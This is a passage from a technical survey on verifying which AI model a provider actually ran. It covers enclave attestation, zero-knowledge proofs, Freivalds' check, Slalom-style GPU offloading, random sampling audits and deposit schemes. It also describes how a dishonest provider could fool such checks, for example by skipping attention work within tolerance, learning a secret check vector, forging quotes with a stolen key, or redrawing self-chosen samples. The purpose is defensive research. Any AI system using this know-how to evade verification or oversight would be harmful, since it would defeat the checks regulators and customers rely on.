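A verifier could also accept small differences, as some methods do without a cryptographic proof. *TopLoc* (2025) compares compact records of the model's floating-point activations, and Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compare the tokens a service returns with the predictions of a trusted copy. Both methods require the verifier to have the model, so they suit an auditor better than a customer.

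FlashProve's optional setting allows tokens other than the integer model's first choice. The verifier then has to judge whether the setting permits too much deviation, and as Ticong explains, a reply that passes may not have come from the model at all. Counting deviations is useful only if a cheaper model would produce many more of them. A smaller model from the same family probably chooses the same token as the larger one for most easy words, so the regulator would have to test likely substitutes before setting a limit.

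Song applies the tolerance to single operations instead of whole answers. For each operation it checks, the proof starts from the inputs the serving program actually used, recalculates the result and allows only that operation's rounding error. Errors therefore don't build up from layer to layer, and the provider can keep its ordinary floating-point software. In tests on five models, the check wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. That is encouraging, but the count alone isn't enough to confirm his target of one failure in a million answers. The true rate could still be 1.6 wrong rejections in a million blocks, in which case a proof that checked 300 blocks would fail for about one in 2,000 answers.

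The tolerance also lets a provider cheat. In the attention step, a model weighs every earlier token, and most of the weights in a long text are close to zero. A provider can skip those tokens and change the result by less than the permitted rounding error. Song measured how much computation an ideal cheater, who knew in advance which tokens to skip, could save on a 4-billion-parameter model. When the proof checked only the output of the attention step, the saving was 12–15% with about 4,000 tokens of context and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000. Checking one more value from each attention step reduced these figures to 6–8% and 19–37%.

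Savings that barely change the output may not matter to a customer, but they probably matter to a regulator who wants to know exactly which computation a company ran. That regulator has good reason to insist on the integer version. If a provider won't accept lower quality, allowing a tolerance for each operation looks more practical than making floating point repeatable, although the evidence for it so far comes from a preprint by a single author.

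### Extending the chain to evaluations

Regulators usually base approval on test results, so a customer may also want evidence that an answer came from the model that passed the tests. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* singled out this use because an evaluation may no longer be valid once a provider modifies the model.

Schnabl and colleagues do this with attestation alone. The auditor sends encrypted test code and questions to an enclave, and the provider sends the encrypted model. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave hashes the code, questions and model, runs the test in a sandbox, and signs the hashes together with a single result $R$. The signed hashes and result go into a public log. When a customer later sends a prompt, a serving enclave checks whether its model's hash matches the one in the log and stops if it doesn't. Each answer comes with an attestation that covers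 the model, the prompt, the answer and $R$.

The paper's prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to 4 bits, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of processor cores outside an enclave and 202 on an ordinary GPU. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 outside it and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the overhead as 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. Most of the enclave's overhead comes from the lack of a GPU, and newer confidential GPUs would avoid that part.

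The prototype also shows why the links between formats matter. The compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly and the 16-bit version 58.9%, though the two runs also allowed different amounts of context. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could serve the full model and present the compressed model's result as an approximation. The attestation would show that one model came from the other, but not that they behave alike.

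A provider who can rerun the audit could also publish only its best result, and the attestation would still be genuine. The same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% in three set-ups, and the paper attributes the differences to random sampling. To prevent this selection, the auditor should supply a nonce that fixes the random numbers, and the log should record every audit when it begins.

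A cryptographic proof could instead establish that the committed model produced these answers to the committed questions. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) proposed packaging such proofs over whole datasets as evidence of a model's performance. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so 500 questions would cost at most $32. Calculating the score from multiple-choice answers adds almost nothing to that cost. If a second AI model grades the answers, the provider must also commit to that model and prove its computation.

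An auditor who fears that the provider will train on the questions still needs the prover to run inside an enclave, because the prover has to read them. The enclave would protect the questions, but confidence in the score would no longer depend on the hardware alone.

### Extending the chain to training data

*Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to training. One enclave attests to a property of a dataset, such as the proportion of women in it. Another trains the model and signs the hashes of the dataset, the training settings and the finished weights. Further attestations cover accuracy, fairness and individual answers. The verifier accepts the attestations only if the hashes match from one to the next, because evidence that a dataset is balanced is useless if the provider trained the model on different data.

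The researchers tested this with Intel SGX and a small image classifier. Training took 514 seconds, and signing the attestation took 5 milliseconds. Measuring accuracy took 3.5 seconds, and signing took 6 milliseconds. Starting the enclave added more than 30 seconds each time. Signing added little time in both cases, but these results don't show how much an enclave slows training, and the network was tiny compared with language models.

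Every link in this chain is an attestation, so someone who steals one key can forge them all. The risk grows with time, because a customer may rely on a training quote several years after the training, and by then a forger may have extracted the chip's key and used it to sign a false quote. A public log with reliable dates would help, because a quote logged before anyone could extract the key is still good evidence.

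Proofs could replace some of these links at modest cost. Proving the proportion of women in a committed dataset only requires a count, and proving a model's accuracy means proving its answers to a test set. Neither proofs nor attestation can establish that the entries in the dataset are true. Training is much harder to prove. At Solberg's price for inference, proving one forward pass over ten trillion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $156 million, not counting the calculations that adjust the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but until it is far cheaper, the link between the dataset and the weights will probably have to rely on hardware attestation.

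## Dividing the work between an enclave and mathematics

In a joint protocol, the enclave runs the model and then a prover proves the same run. Giving hardware and mathematics different jobs can take less computation. An enclave can protect secret data while a proof establishes that the answer is correct, or a small enclave can check the arithmetic of a fast, untrusted accelerator. The damage from a broken enclave then depends on the job it was doing.

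### Attested execution as a formal model

Anyone who wants to divide the work has to know exactly what an enclave is supposed to provide. Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, describe it as an ideal machine with two commands. "Install" loads a program into a new enclave and returns an identifier $e$. "Resume" runs the program on an input, together with whatever the program kept in memory from earlier calls:

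$$(\mathit{out}, \mathit{mem}') = \mathit{prog}(\mathit{in}, \mathit{mem})$$

The machine then signs the identifier, the program and the output with the maker's secret key:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\mathit{msk}}(e, \mathit{prog}, \mathit{out})$$

The model uses one signing key in place of the chain of certificates that links a real manufacturer to its chips. It assumes that the program runs as written, that the program's memory stays hidden from the machine's owner, and that nobody can extract the key. Pass and his co-authors prove what follows if a chip meets these assumptions, but they don't claim that any existing chip does.

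Because an enclave can keep state between calls, it can limit how much it reveals in total. In one example, a hospital gives a database to a cloud server, and an enclave answers statistical questions about it until the answers have revealed as much about the patients as the hospital allows. Software alone can't enforce such a limit, however well the hospital disguises the program, because the server can copy it and start again. Real enclaves have a similar weakness. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments*, warn of rewind attacks, in which the host gives the enclave an old copy of its saved state. A rewound enclave would lose count of the questions it had answered. An AI company that lets an auditor ask a secret model a fixed number of questions would face the same problem.

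In this model, one maker's key signs for everybody, so a quote can be used outside the exchange that produced it. A customer could show it to a court as evidence that a genuine chip gave the answer. A verifier of AI usually wants that, but a participant in a multiparty computation may want to be able to deny having taken part. Pass and colleagues proved that if even one participant has no such chip, the participants need some further setup to achieve universal composability, a strict standard under which a protocol stays secure whatever else runs beside it. If there are only two parties and both have chips that sign anonymously, this problem does not arise, because whoever shows the quote could have made it on their own chip.

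Adding a trusted clock to each party's chip, a small change to the hardware, prevents either party from taking the result and leaving the other without it. The parties' enclaves compute the result but withhold it until a deadline far in the future. The enclaves then exchange acknowledgements, each of which halves the receiver's deadline. If one party drops out and gets the result in round $r$, the other gets it by round $2r$.

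### An enclave made of glass

Hidden memory is probably the hardest of the model's assumptions to secure. A program's running time, memory accesses and power use can all reveal the data it is processing. Li and colleagues point out that even a binary search reveals its target through the sequence of memory locations it reads.

In *Sealed-Glass Proofs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) dropped this assumption and kept the other two. In their transparent enclave, the machine's owner can see everything the program does but cannot change it, and the attestation key stays secret. They observed that this is enough for a zero-knowledge proof, because the prover owns the machine and the leak shows her only her own secrets.

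Suppose an AI provider runs such an enclave on its own machine. The program reads $W$, confirms that the weights match the commitment $c$, computes $y = f(W,x)$, and signs $c$, $x$ and $y$. The provider can see $W$ in memory, but it already had $W$. The verifier sees only the quote, which reveals nothing about $W$ beyond the statement itself. This serves the same purpose as a zero-knowledge proof and runs at roughly the speed of ordinary computation, but its soundness depends on the chip. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, makes a similar comparison for enclaves in general, finding hardware-based proofs faster and often easier to use with existing code, but conceding that the trust in hardware may be unacceptable for some applications.

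Tramèr and colleagues built a market for software flaws on this idea. A seller who knows an unpublished flaw uses an enclave to prove that the flaw can be exploited, and a blockchain contract handles the payment. Their design makes the exchange fair, stops a buyer from unfairly withdrawing the bounty, and resists dishonest sellers who try to clog the system.

A transparent enclave cannot hide other parties' secrets from the provider, who would see a customer's prompt or an auditor's unpublished test questions as soon as they entered the enclave. If the provider rents the machine, the machine's owner would also see $W$.

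Transparent enclaves appeal to chip makers because only the small piece of code that signs quotes has to withstand leaks. AMD's chips behaved like transparent enclaves under the TEE.fail attack, which exposed a virtual machine's secrets but not the attestation key. Intel's chips did not, because their attestation key leaked too. The Battering RAM attack violates the model on both makers' chips, because an attacker who can write to protected memory can also change what the program does.

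### A prover on somebody else's machine

In the opposite arrangement, the proof establishes correctness and the enclave only keeps the inputs secret. Phala, a company that rents out enclaves, notes in its documentation that the machine generating a zero-knowledge proof needs access to the secret inputs. *Evaluation of zk-SNARKs inside TEEs* (2025), a poster from the Technical University of Munich, is motivated by devices too weak to generate their own proofs. Their owners can send the job to a cloud provider, but the provider may then see the secret inputs.

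An AI provider could be in the same position. If proving had an overhead like FlashProve's, the provider might well rent extra machines for it, and their owner could copy $W$. To prevent this, the provider can send $W$ and the customer's prompt only to an enclave that has presented an acceptable quote, runs the prover's software, and outputs only the proof.

The verifier checks the proof and can ignore the quote. Attestation protects the people whose secrets enter the enclave, who may have no interest in the proof. Someone who breaks the enclave can read $W$ and $x$ but cannot get a false statement accepted, because soundness holds against every prover. An attacker who can also alter the prover's software could make honest proofs fail, or make the random numbers that hide $W$ predictable, which might let anyone who later reads the proofs learn something about the weights. Splitting $W$ across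 enclaves from several makers would reduce the damage from one break.

Succinct, the company behind SP1, sells this as Private Proving. SP1 is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that proves an ordinary program ran correctly. Phala, whose cloud hosts the service, says it runs on NVIDIA H200 GPUs in confidential mode, with Intel TDX protecting the cloud virtual machine and dstack managing the software. Canavero's *ZKR-TEE* describes another implementation, which puts a rollup's prover inside an enclave.

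Zhou, of Phala, puts the enclave's overhead below 20% for complex programs and attributes it mainly to memory encryption. Short programs slow down proportionally more because they have less work over which to spread the overhead. Phala's *Performance Benchmark* used a virtual machine with eight processor cores, 32 GB of memory and one H200. Its comparison with Amazon's machines used Succinct's existing results, so the comparison also reflects differences between the machines. Phala sells the product it tested, but its figures are not implausible next to the slowdowns others have measured for AI inference in confidential mode.

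If the same 20% applied to FlashProve, its overhead would rise from 72 times to about 86. This is a rough estimate because SP1 proves other kinds of programs, but it suggests that a provider with the resources to make the proofs can also make them in an enclave.

The TEE.fail attack defeated this same combination of TDX, NVIDIA's confidential mode and dstack, so the owner of a rented machine could use a forged attestation quote to obtain the secrets. Succinct's customers would then lose their privacy, but nobody who relied on the proofs would accept a false result.

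### Freivalds' check

Confidential GPUs are not always available. Song objects that attestation ties a protocol to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A provider could instead run the heavy arithmetic on any accelerator and check the results in a small enclave on the main processor. This saves time only if checking the results takes much less work than computing them. Rusins Freivalds published a suitable check for matrix products in 1977.

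Suppose the accelerator receives two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ and claims that their product is $C$. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications. The enclave draws a random vector $r$ instead and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes $3n^2$ multiplications. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the standard method takes $n^3$, or about 1,365 times as many when $n = 4{,}096$.

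If $C$ is correct, the two sides always agree. If it is wrong, the difference $D = C - AB$ has at least one entry $D_{ij}$ that is not zero. The two sides agree only if $Dr = 0$, and row $i$ of that equation reads

$$D_{i1}r_1 + D_{i2}r_2 + \dots + D_{in}r_n = 0$$

Once every entry of $r$ except $r_j$ is fixed, only one value of $r_j$ solves the equation, because $D_{ij}$ is not zero. If the enclave draws each entry from a set $S$ of numbers in the field, it picks that value for $r_j$ with probability at most $1/|S|$. Repeating the test $k$ times with independent vectors lowers the bound to $1/|S|^k$.

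For an example modulo 101, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The accelerator returns 51 in place of 50. The enclave draws $r = (2, 5)$ and computes $Br = (40, 54)$, then $A(Br) = (148, 336)$, which is $(47, 33)$ modulo 101. It then uses the accelerator's matrix $C$ to compute $Cr = (148, 341)$, which is $(47, 38)$ modulo 101. The second entries differ, so the enclave rejects the result. It would have missed this error only if $r_2$ had been 0, which has a probability of 1 in 101.

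If the accelerator had had access to $r$ in advance, it could have returned $(48, 48)$ as the second row. Both entries are wrong, but $48\cdot 2 + 48\cdot 5 = 336$, which is what the correct row gives. The enclave therefore has to keep $r$ secret at least until it has received $C$.

The sumcheck protocol also tests matrix products at random points, but the prover does extra work so that the verifier can do very little. Freivalds' check adds no work for the accelerator, but whoever runs it needs both matrices being multiplied. A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights, but an enclave on the provider's machine can hold them, run the check, and sign the checked answer for the customer.

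### Slalom, layer by layer

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) built such a system from a desktop Intel processor with SGX and an ordinary NVIDIA GPU. The GPU ran image classifiers more than 50 times as fast as the enclave, which had to work within 128 MB of protected memory. Slalom sends the GPU matrix products and convolutions, which are image operations that can be rewritten as matrix products. The enclave does the remaining steps, which for VGG16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, make up about 1.5% of the computation on one processor thread.

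Slalom first converts the weights and inputs to integers modulo a prime just under 17 million, which lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. In its private version, a layer with weights $W$ then goes as follows:

1. Before any request arrives, the enclave draws a random mask $z$ and computes $u = zW$. It also draws a secret vector $r$ and computes $Wr$.
2. When the layer's input $x$ is ready, the enclave sends $x + z$ to the GPU. To the GPU, this looks like random numbers.
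3. The GPU returns $(x+z)W$.
4. The enclave subtracts $u$, which leaves $y = xW$.
5. It runs Freivalds' check by comparing $y \cdot r$ with $x \cdot (Wr)$.
6. It applies the layer's non-linear function to $y$. The result is the next layer's input, which gets its own mask.

Working modulo 101, let $W$ be the matrix $A$ from the example above, $x = (3, 4)$ and $z = (50, 70)$. The enclave has prepared $u = (58, 77)$. It sends $(53, 74)$ to the GPU, which returns $(73, 99)$, and the enclave subtracts $u$ to get $y = (15, 22)$. To check $y$, it again uses $r = (2, 5)$, for which it has prepared $Wr = (12, 26)$. Both $15\cdot 2 + 22\cdot 5$ and $3\cdot 12 + 4\cdot 26$ equal 140, so it accepts $y$.

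Precomputing $Wr$ is essential when the input is a single vector, because computing it for each check would take as many multiplications as computing $xW$. With $Wr$ ready, the check needs only one multiplication for each entry of $x$ and $y$. The enclave can reuse $r$ as long as the GPU never sees it. The enclave also no longer has to hold the weights, which reduced the memory needed for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB.

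Tramèr and Boneh ran the check twice per layer, with random entries drawn from about a million values, so a false result passes with probability about $2^{-40}$. Over 50 layers, the chance that the enclave accepts any false result from the GPU is less than one in 22 billion. Reusing $r$ raises the bound only in proportion to the number of checks. If a language model needs 450 matrix products per token and writes 1,000 tokens, the chance that any false product passes in those 450,000 checks is below one in two million.

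The table gives the speed of each classifier as a multiple of its speed when it ran wholly inside the enclave.

| Classifier | Verified | Verified and private |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| ResNet, several sizes | 6.6 to 14.4 | 4.4 to 9.0 |
| MobileNet, modified | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| MobileNet, standard | 3.6 | – |

The paper summarizes these speedups as 6 to 20 times for verified inference and 4 to 11 times when inference is also private. The standard MobileNet falls outside the first range because it was designed to minimize the arithmetic per layer, so checking saves less. The modified version drops a non-linear step between two operations so the enclave can check both at once. The private ResNet figures come from a preliminary version that performed all the operations but did not use properly constructed values of $u$.

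The figures for private inference also leave out the work of preparing masks. Computing $u = zW$ takes the enclave as much work as running the layer, and each mask can be used only once. Preparing masks in advance therefore helps only a service with quiet periods, which can do this work then and answer quickly when requests arrive. If the service is busy all day, its enclave still has to do as much work as it did originally.

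Slalom also exposes the weights $W$ to the GPU. This is acceptable if the provider owns the machine, but a provider who rents it would reveal $W$ to the machine's owner.

### Why language models strain the method

Slalom's preparation depends on fixed weights. In the attention step, a language model multiplies activations by other activations, and both depend on the text. Call the two matrices $Q$ and $K$, and mask them with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The GPU would return

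$$(Q+Z_1)(K+Z_2)^{\top} = QK^{\top} + QZ_2^{\top} + Z_1K^{\top} + Z_1Z_2^{\top}$$

The enclave can compute only the last term in advance. Each of the two middle terms takes as much work to compute as $QK^{\top}$, the product the enclave is offloading to the GPU.

The amount of data transferred is another obstacle. Slalom moved more than 50 MB between the enclave and the GPU to classify one image with VGG16. A language model would repeat the exchange at every layer for every token it generates, with additional exchanges around the softmax. Some numbers are also too large for Slalom's prime modulus. In the models that Solberg proved, a single sum can reach about 500 million, about 30 times that modulus.

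In 2018, the alternative to Slalom was a processor 50 times slower than the GPU. NVIDIA extended enclaves to its GPUs in 2023 (*Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, 2024), and the alternative is now a confidential GPU that loses a few percent of its speed. A provider with recent NVIDIA chips therefore doesn't need Slalom for speed. It is still useful for trust, because a verifier who relies on Freivalds' check for the GPU's results doesn't need the GPU's maker to be honest.

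*SpliTEE* (2026) addresses only secrecy. It replaces Slalom's full masks with noise that satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much the GPU can learn about an input but does not hide the input completely. For comparison, the paper also adapts Slalom's masks to a language model. Generation with the masks takes 2 seconds longer than with the noise for 400 tokens and almost 5 seconds longer for 800, or about 5 to 6 extra milliseconds per token. SpliTEE assumes that the GPU computes honestly and omits Freivalds' check, so it gives a verifier no evidence that the GPU used the right model.

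*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) takes up the other half of Slalom. Its system, VeriAttn, runs most of the attention step on the GPU, including the non-linear part, and checks the results inside the enclave. To reduce waiting, it overlaps the stages of processing a prompt. While the model writes its answer, VeriAttn divides the stored data about earlier tokens between the enclave and the GPU, and each computes attention for its share.

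*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the live exchange. Its system, AFTune, lets the provider run the model on ordinary accelerators at full speed. The provider divides the model into groups of consecutive layers, stores the activations at each boundary, and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer can later choose a group to check. An enclave on a main processor then loads the stored values, confirms that they match the hashes, recomputes the group, and compares the result with the stored output. The enclave never has to hold the whole model because it recomputes one group at a time. Each group's output is the next group's input, so the whole run is correct if every group is correct.

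Recomputation works for any operation, so attention needs no special treatment. But the enclave must repeat all the computation in the part it checks, so Jin and colleagues have the customer check only a sample. The comparison allows for floating-point differences, which may let a provider skip some work, as Song's measurements of such tolerances showed for attention.

AFTune also covers fine-tuning, with groups that span several training steps and layers. Tramèr and Boneh had left training as an open problem. The weights change at every step, so values such as $Wr$ and $zW$ soon go out of date, and training is harder to do in integer arithmetic. GINN and GOAT, two later systems that the VeriAttn paper cites, use enclaves to check training on a GPU.

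### What each side loses when the enclave breaks

In some of these designs, an attacker who can only read an enclave's memory does far less damage than one who has the attestation key. Unless noted otherwise, the table covers the case where the provider owns the machine.

| Design | Attacker reads the enclave's memory | Attacker has the attestation key |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent enclave | Neither side loses anything | The verifier loses correctness |
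| Proof made in a rented enclave | The prover loses the weights, and customers lose any prompts sent there; correctness survives | The same losses, because a forged quote is enough to obtain the secrets |
| Slalom | The customer loses the prompt, and the verifier loses correctness | The same losses |
| Recomputed groups of layers (AFTune) | The verifier loses nothing; the prover loses weights only if it rents the machine | The verifier loses correctness |

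A stolen key also harms honest provers. Once the maker revokes the key, verifiers stop accepting those provers' attestation quotes. This doesn't matter in the second design, where the verifier never needed the quotes. In the other three, a verifier worried about a stolen key still needs a separate proof and a rule that both the quote and the proof must pass.

Slalom loses correctness even when an attacker can only read from the enclave, because its check depends on keeping the vector $r$ secret. A provider who learns $r$ can make the GPU return wrong results that satisfy the check, as the row $(48, 48)$ did above. The provider could then run a cheaper model, and the genuine enclave would sign its answers.

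The enclave could avoid this by drawing a new $r$ after each result arrives, when the GPU can no longer change its answer. It would then have to calculate $Wr$ every time, which removes the whole saving for a single input vector. For 32 requests processed together, though, calculating $Wr$ takes only about 1/32 of the multiplications in the layer, and for a long prompt, whose tokens form one large matrix, it takes much less. Tramèr and Boneh found batched checks impractical in SGX because of its small memory, but outside an enclave they got good speedups without storing any secrets. Today's enclaves can hold an entire virtual machine, so memory is much less of an obstacle. Even with a fresh $r$, a leak would still expose the customer's prompt.

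## Attesting every answer and proving a random sample

Proving an answer with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much computation as serving it, so a provider can attest to all of its answers but prove only a few. This works only if the provider can't tell in advance which answers it will have to prove.

### The order of events

With the weights $W$, the commitment $c$ and the quotes of the joint protocol, a day's traffic would go through these steps:

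1. The enclave answers each request and returns a quote containing $d = H(c, x, y, n)$.
2. At the end of the day, the provider puts all the $d$ values into a Merkle tree and publishes the top value, which fixes the whole list.
3. Customers check that the list contains their own $d$. For a million answers, this takes 20 hashes.
4. A draw that the provider could not predict picks some of the answers.
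5. The provider proves those answers, or someone who holds the weights recomputes them.

Some customers, though not all, have to do the third step because the draw can't pick an answer that is missing from the list. If the provider leaves out 10,000 false answers and one customer in a hundred checks, about a hundred people will notice.

A regulator who draws the sample doesn't have to read the customers' prompts, because the proof can keep $x$ and $y$ secret while showing that they hash to the published $d$. The customer has already checked that $d$ matches the real prompt and answer, so the provider can't substitute an easier prompt.

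*EigenAI* (2026) describes recomputation in a commercial network. The operator publishes an encrypted record of each request and a signed receipt. An auditor reruns the request with the same software, graphics driver and random seed, and compares the hash of the output with the one in the receipt. The auditor needs the model and the decrypted prompt to do this.

The large closed services don't yet offer the first step, attesting every answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attested inference, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any. It estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required attested inference, because the hardware is already in production use.

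### What a sample catches

Suppose a service gives a million answers and the draw picks each with probability $p = 0.001$. Proving the thousand or so selected answers adds $72 \times 0.001 = 0.072$, or about 7%, to the computation used for serving. If every request fits within FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove the sample in about 2.6 hours.

If $k$ answers are false, the draw finds $pk$ of them on average and misses them all with probability $(1-p)^k$. When 1% of the million are false, $k$ is 10,000. The draw then finds about 10, and the chance that it finds none is

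$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

A single false answer, however, escapes 99.9% of the time.

| False answers | All escape, 0.1% sampled (about 7% extra computation) | All escape, 1% sampled (about 72% extra) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | practically never |

The formula depends on the number of false answers, not their share of the traffic. A provider that gives false answers to all 200 requests from one small customer, and to no one else, escapes detection 82% of the time at the lower sampling rate.

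Sampling therefore works well against a provider that wants to save money. A cheaper model saves very little per answer, so the provider has to use it often, and if 0.1% of answers are sampled, it can expect to be caught after about a thousand false ones. Sampling also suits a regulator who wants to know whether a service ran the approved model throughout a quarter. It works poorly when a single false answer is enough to do the damage, as when an intruder inserts a vulnerability into one piece of generated code or a lender alters the result for one applicant. Someone who relies heavily on a particular answer should ask for a proof of it, which the provider can still produce later because the commitment fixes what it has to prove.

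The quote protects against a single false answer, as long as the cheater has no attestation key. At the invented 0.10 probability of a forged quote, one false answer gets through with probability $0.10 \times 0.999$, or just under 0.10, so the sample adds almost no protection. Against a provider with a stolen key, the sample is the only protection. It can also give the verifier a sign of forgery, which quotes alone do not. If a valid quote accompanies an answer that the provider cannot prove, the key, the enclave's program or the proof software has failed, and the verifier has reason to stop trusting that chip's other quotes until it knows which.

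### Who makes the draw

All these probabilities assume that the provider gets only one random draw. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) shows how a provider that chooses the sample itself can draw again. The paper's system divides a model's run into chunks, commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, and proves the first chunk, the last chunk and a few random ones in between. A hash of the commitments can choose the random chunks, as in the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. But a cheating provider can then keep trying invented boundary values until the sample misses the false part.

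On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, so a fabrication that would escape detection in only one draw in a thousand would take about 12.5 seconds to get through. The same heuristic is safe for the random numbers in a sumcheck, because a false claim is so unlikely to pass that no feasible number of attempts helps.

The remedy is to take the randomness from outside, for example from the auditor or a public beacon that publishes random numbers on a schedule. Lim and Yong add that the auditor must accept exactly one set of commitments per request before the random number appears. Otherwise the provider could register many sets and keep the one with the most favourable draw. Letting the provider choose among past beacon values would give it the same advantage.

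The largest run, with Llama-2-70B, shows how little a small sample covers. The system divided the model into 163 chunks and proved five, three of which it chose at random from 161. If one of those 161 chunks is false, an audit has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of selecting it. Detecting the same fault would take 37 independent audits for an even chance and 160 for a 95% chance. A provider trying to save computation would save little by falsifying only one chunk, because it would still have to compute every other chunk correctly from the one before it. An intruder who only wants to change the answer isn't trying to save computation, so they could falsify a single chunk and compute the rest correctly.

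### Sampling inside one answer

FlashProve-Next also proves random parts of an answer instead of the whole. The number of parts depends on how often the provider can retry. Suppose half of the computation behind an answer is wrong. Each sampled part then has a 1/2 chance of missing the fault, and $k$ parts all miss it with probability $2^{-k}$. If the provider can try $Q$ times, its chance of getting a faulty answer accepted is at most $Q \cdot 2^{-k}$.

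Song allows for $Q = 2^{64}$ attempts over the life of the service and wants the total chance of a false acceptance to stay below $2^{-40}$. He reserves half of that for the sampling, so $k$ must satisfy

$$2^{64} \cdot 2^{-k} \le 2^{-41}$$

which gives $k = 105$. In a second setting, the server publishes a hash of its commitments when the answer ends, and the client or an auditor records it before releasing a random seed. The provider can't retry privately, so Song budgets for $2^{30}$ draws. He also accepts an error of $2^{-20}$, and the number falls to 51. Part of the reduction comes from the weaker target. With $2^{30}$ draws and the original error of $2^{-40}$, the number is 71.

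The proof needs that many samples from each of three pools: the processing of the input, the computation that generates the answer, and the choice of each word. With a single pool, a provider could hide the most profitable cheating. After a prompt of 10,000 tokens, generating 500 more takes about 5% of the computation, so a provider could generate the whole answer with a cheaper model and still have about 95% of the pool correct.

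The calculation assumed a fault in half of the computation because that is the default threshold. If a provider gets just under half of the computation wrong in either of the first two pools, or just under half of the words, the proof doesn't guarantee detection. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples per pool from 105 to 691 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Song defends the default by arguing that ordinary cheating is coarse. Sending a request to a smaller model makes every part of the computation wrong, and mixing two models to stay under the threshold means keeping both in memory.

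The defence is reasonable for a customer who fears being overcharged, but it depends on how the proof counts wrong parts. In a test on a model with 600 million parameters, Song skipped every second layer and filled the gaps with zeros, which trivially pass a multiplication check. This saved 38% of the computation, but under his first counting rule only 0.01% of the computation was wrong. He changed the rule so that a fault also counts against the operations that depend on it. He estimates that another trick, setting the early part of a text to zero above a certain layer, could save about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% counts as wrong. He leaves this trick out of scope as too exotic, and nobody has measured how it affects the answers.

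Even with sampling inside each answer, a proof for the same small model with an outside seed took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song therefore proves at most 1% of answers, which roughly doubles the service's computation. He rejects attestation because it moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware. That is a good argument against replacing proofs with quotes, but a weaker one against adding quotes to proofs, since his design leaves at least 99% of answers unchecked.

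### Optimistic TEE-Rollups

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines quotes, sampling and fines in a design for networks where strangers sell AI answers. Chan, Ding and their colleagues all work at DGrid AI, a company in that business. In the first tier, the customer gets an answer and a quote after about half a second. In the second, anyone may dispute a published answer during a set period. In the third, a contract picks fewer than 1% of answers at random and requires a zero-knowledge proof for each. A provider that loses a dispute or fails a check forfeits a deposit.

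If a false answer gains the provider $G$, the deposit is $L$, and the chance of detection is $P$, cheating does not pay when

$$(1-P)\,G < P\,L$$

The deposit must therefore exceed $G(1-P)/P$, which is 99 times the gain when $P = 0.01$. The paper's prices are $0.90 per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model and $0.10 for one with 8 billion, so substituting the smaller model saves $0.0008 on an answer of 1,000 tokens, and a deposit of eight cents would deter it. A provider that made the substitution a million times would save $800 and almost certainly fail a check, so the deposit would only have to exceed $800. But if falsifying one answer lets the provider steal $1,000 in a trade, the deposit has to exceed $99,000.

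The detection probability in this argument doesn't match Chan and colleagues' algorithm, in which the contract checks a batch with probability 1% and then requires a proof of only one answer in it. In a batch of 100, each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. If a million answers contain 10,000 false ones, the contract finds one of them on average and misses them all 37% of the time. Drawing each answer separately at 1% would find about a hundred. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of detection, the deposit would have to be 9,999 times the gain instead of 99 times. The algorithm also opens the dispute period only if it doesn't check the batch, so nobody can challenge the other 99 answers in a checked batch.

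A more basic problem with the disputes is that they depend on an outsider recomputing the answer from the prompt and comparing it with the provider's. Chan and colleagues expect the chance of detection to approach 1 as long as one honest outsider is watching. But outsiders can't read the prompt, because the customer encrypts it to the enclave, and they would also need the weights. For a private prompt or a closed model, only the random checks remain, and $P$ is again at most 1%. The provider can't read the prompt either, so it can produce the required proof only by running the prover inside an enclave.

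The design could give outsiders their own enclaves with access to the prompts, but a flaw in that type of chip could then compromise both the answer and the challenge to it. If the model is open, customers could instead recheck their own answers or reveal a prompt when they suspect fraud.

The quote in this design also omits the commitment to the weights. The contract identifies the model only by the program's measurement, so the customer relies on the program to check the weights' hash.

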